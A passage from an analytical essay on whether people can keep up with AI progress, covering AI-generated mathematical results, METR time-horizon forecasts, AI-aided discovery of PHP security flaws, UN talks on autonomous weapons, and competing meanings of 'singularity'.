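It is unclear whether explanation can catch up. Mathematicians can study one difficult proof for years. If hundreds arrive each year, many may never have a willing reader, and the medallists argue that ideas conceived by AI would then "never become fully alive". The declaration dates the dramatic improvement in AI's mathematics to "the last few months", too short a time to tell whether the backlog will keep growing once mathematicians have reorganised their work.

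### Who has the ideas?

People have fallen further behind as contributors, at least on some well-defined problems. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. It can sort the links by price and accept each one in turn unless its two towns are already connected. With a million links, sorting alone takes about 20 million comparisons.

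The new algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, and it doesn't rely on chance. Computer scientists had long wanted such a method. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

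The three researchers did not contribute the central idea, which is a real loss on a problem that people had worked on for decades. But they added to other people's understanding by verifying, simplifying and clarifying, which the Fields medallists say is much of what mathematics is for.

People also remain ahead at tasks that require judgment. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, but its researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. It is harder to reward a good choice of research direction,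 because nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

The arrangement may be hard to sustain. The medallists explain that supervisors often choose problems mainly to develop students' skills. If an AI solves those problems first, students have less reason to struggle with them, and that struggle is how people learn to judge and explain harder work. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports Tao's view that mathematicians need to come together and "reimagine what it means to be a mathematician".

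### Can anyone still predict it?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, now double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

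A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, so the best public models would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027. The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A change of that size would put the 2027 prediction between about 220 and 350 hours.

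The current horizon is less certain than its growth rate. In the same reanalysis, a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how confusing this can be. In January 2026, before a faster trend was clear, she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of about 15 to 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier.

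However, METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest growth rate, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take about thirteen months. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. Her January forecast may not have been too cautious after all, as she thought it was in March.

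Longer horizons are harder to measure because timing people on longer tasks takes more work. To time a 27-hour task, METR needs a skilled person for most of a working week, and one attempt is not enough. A 270-hour task would take nearly two months, and the horizon would grow by about another 40 percent in that time. METR can estimate the human times instead, as it already does for many long tasks, but estimates make the results noisier.

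Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take people can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but it doesn't account for the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already above 30 minutes.

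A more serious objection is that performance on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. A horizon here is the length of task that an AI completes successfully 80 percent of the time. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of rapid progress to superintelligence, are 111 and 114 times as long.

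If the real horizon were always 33 times shorter, it would still grow, but it would reach any given length about a year and a half later than the test results suggest. Naam, however, finds that the gap is widening, and if so, a fixed delay can't correct for it. Internal data have their own weakness, since employees choose which tasks to give to AI and may hand over messier ones as it improves.

Outsiders cannot predict some things because the information is hidden from them, like the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. They lack that information because of a commercial decision, not because of the limits of the human mind. With those reservations, forecasters are still keeping up with the overall trend but have fallen behind on what it means for any particular kind of work.

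### Patches and treaties

People's control over technology was tested on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, rushed out emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models.

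Once a fix is released, sites need to install it before attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and exploit it. AI lets attackers do this faster, and in this case word of the flaws leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites.

The defenders seem to have succeeded at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. People kept control, although some had to restrict their own services to do so. AI helped the defenders too, since without it the flaws might have stayed in the code until an attacker found them.

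Governments are much slower. On 21 November, after thirteen years of discussion at the United Nations, they agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If METR's trend continued for those two years, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold. Software tasks are a poor guide to what weapons can do, but this gives an idea of how much could change before the draft is finished.

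Rule-making has fallen behind because countries disagree about binding rules, not because diplomats cannot follow the technology. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Reading the technical reports faster would not resolve that disagreement. Von Neumann made much the same objection to a worldwide ban in 1955.

### Outside mathematics and software

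In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) offers a good reason not to generalise from these cases. He argues that AI's effect on the economy depends on how demand for computation responds as the price falls. If the price halves and people buy exactly twice as much, they spend the same amount as before, which economists call an elasticity of one. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to one for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant.

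Small departures from that balance compound. Suppose people spend $100 on computation and the price then halves ten times. If they buy 2.2 times as much after each halving, their spending rises to about $259. If they buy only 1.8 times as much, it falls to about $35. As in Nordhaus's model, computation comes to dominate the economy only in the first case.

Quiggin describes two possible futures on this basis. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, it could transform a few activities, such as coding and mathematics, but change others little. Investors would then lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second future "a bit more plausible" at the moment, citing signs that spending on AI has levelled off, but adds that no one can tell for sure.

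The cases above fit his second future well. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can confuse every living number theorist without changing how long it takes to build a house. The productivity figures are also consistent with his view, since the Stanford tracker had found no break in the trend by July 2026.

Quiggin made a similar observation in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he reprinted below the new argument. His copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day, although he could download shelves of other books in minutes. He wrote that people whose lives centre on computers had experienced extraordinary change, while elsewhere progress had slowed to a crawl. Parts of the review are dated because it predates smartphones and messenger-RNA vaccines. But the contrast it draws is still a problem for anyone who says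 that "humans" can no longer keep up, since in November 2026 a number theorist might agree while a bus driver might have noticed little change.

His argument about demand is weaker evidence about whether people still understand, control or contribute to technology. Mathematical proofs cost little and hardly appear in economic statistics, so AI could do most of the original work in several sciences while accounting for a small share of the economy.

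### How people use the word now

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave "singularity" a more reassuring meaning in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "we are past the event horizon", which sounds like Vinge's limit on what anyone can foresee, but he then made forecasts for each of the next two years. The definition he relies on is closer to Kurzweil's, with exponential progress along a smooth curve and people and machines merging gradually. He also draws on Good's idea of recursive self-improvement, describing AI's help with AI research as a "larval version" of it.

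Altman's singularity does not involve people failing to keep pace. He calls it gentle because he expects people to get used to each wonder in turn. Under the popular definition, a change that everyone adapts to would not be a singularity. He forecast that AI systems would probably begin to produce novel insights in 2026. The spanning-tree algorithm is a clear example, so at least Altman predicted that much correctly.

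Quiggin used the word "singularity" in two senses within six weeks. In an October 2026 joke about fusion power, he treated superhuman AI as the test, as Vinge did. His November introduction is about whether AI will take over the economy, which is much closer to Nordhaus's criterion. Both posts reprint a review that describes Kurzweil's singularity as a fundamental change in what it means to be human.

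Other writers use different names for the same prospects. Naam argues against forecasts of "imminent super-intelligence", and Newsroom America refers to fears of "full recursive self-improvement". These terms are more precise because the first describes a level of ability and the second a process, and neither implies anything about whether people will be able to keep up.

The Fields medallists make the complaint closest to the popular definition, though their declaration does not use the word "singularity". They describe results arriving "at faster and faster pace" while the human work of understanding "invariably" takes time. They write that whether AI benefits or damages mathematics will largely depend on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology".
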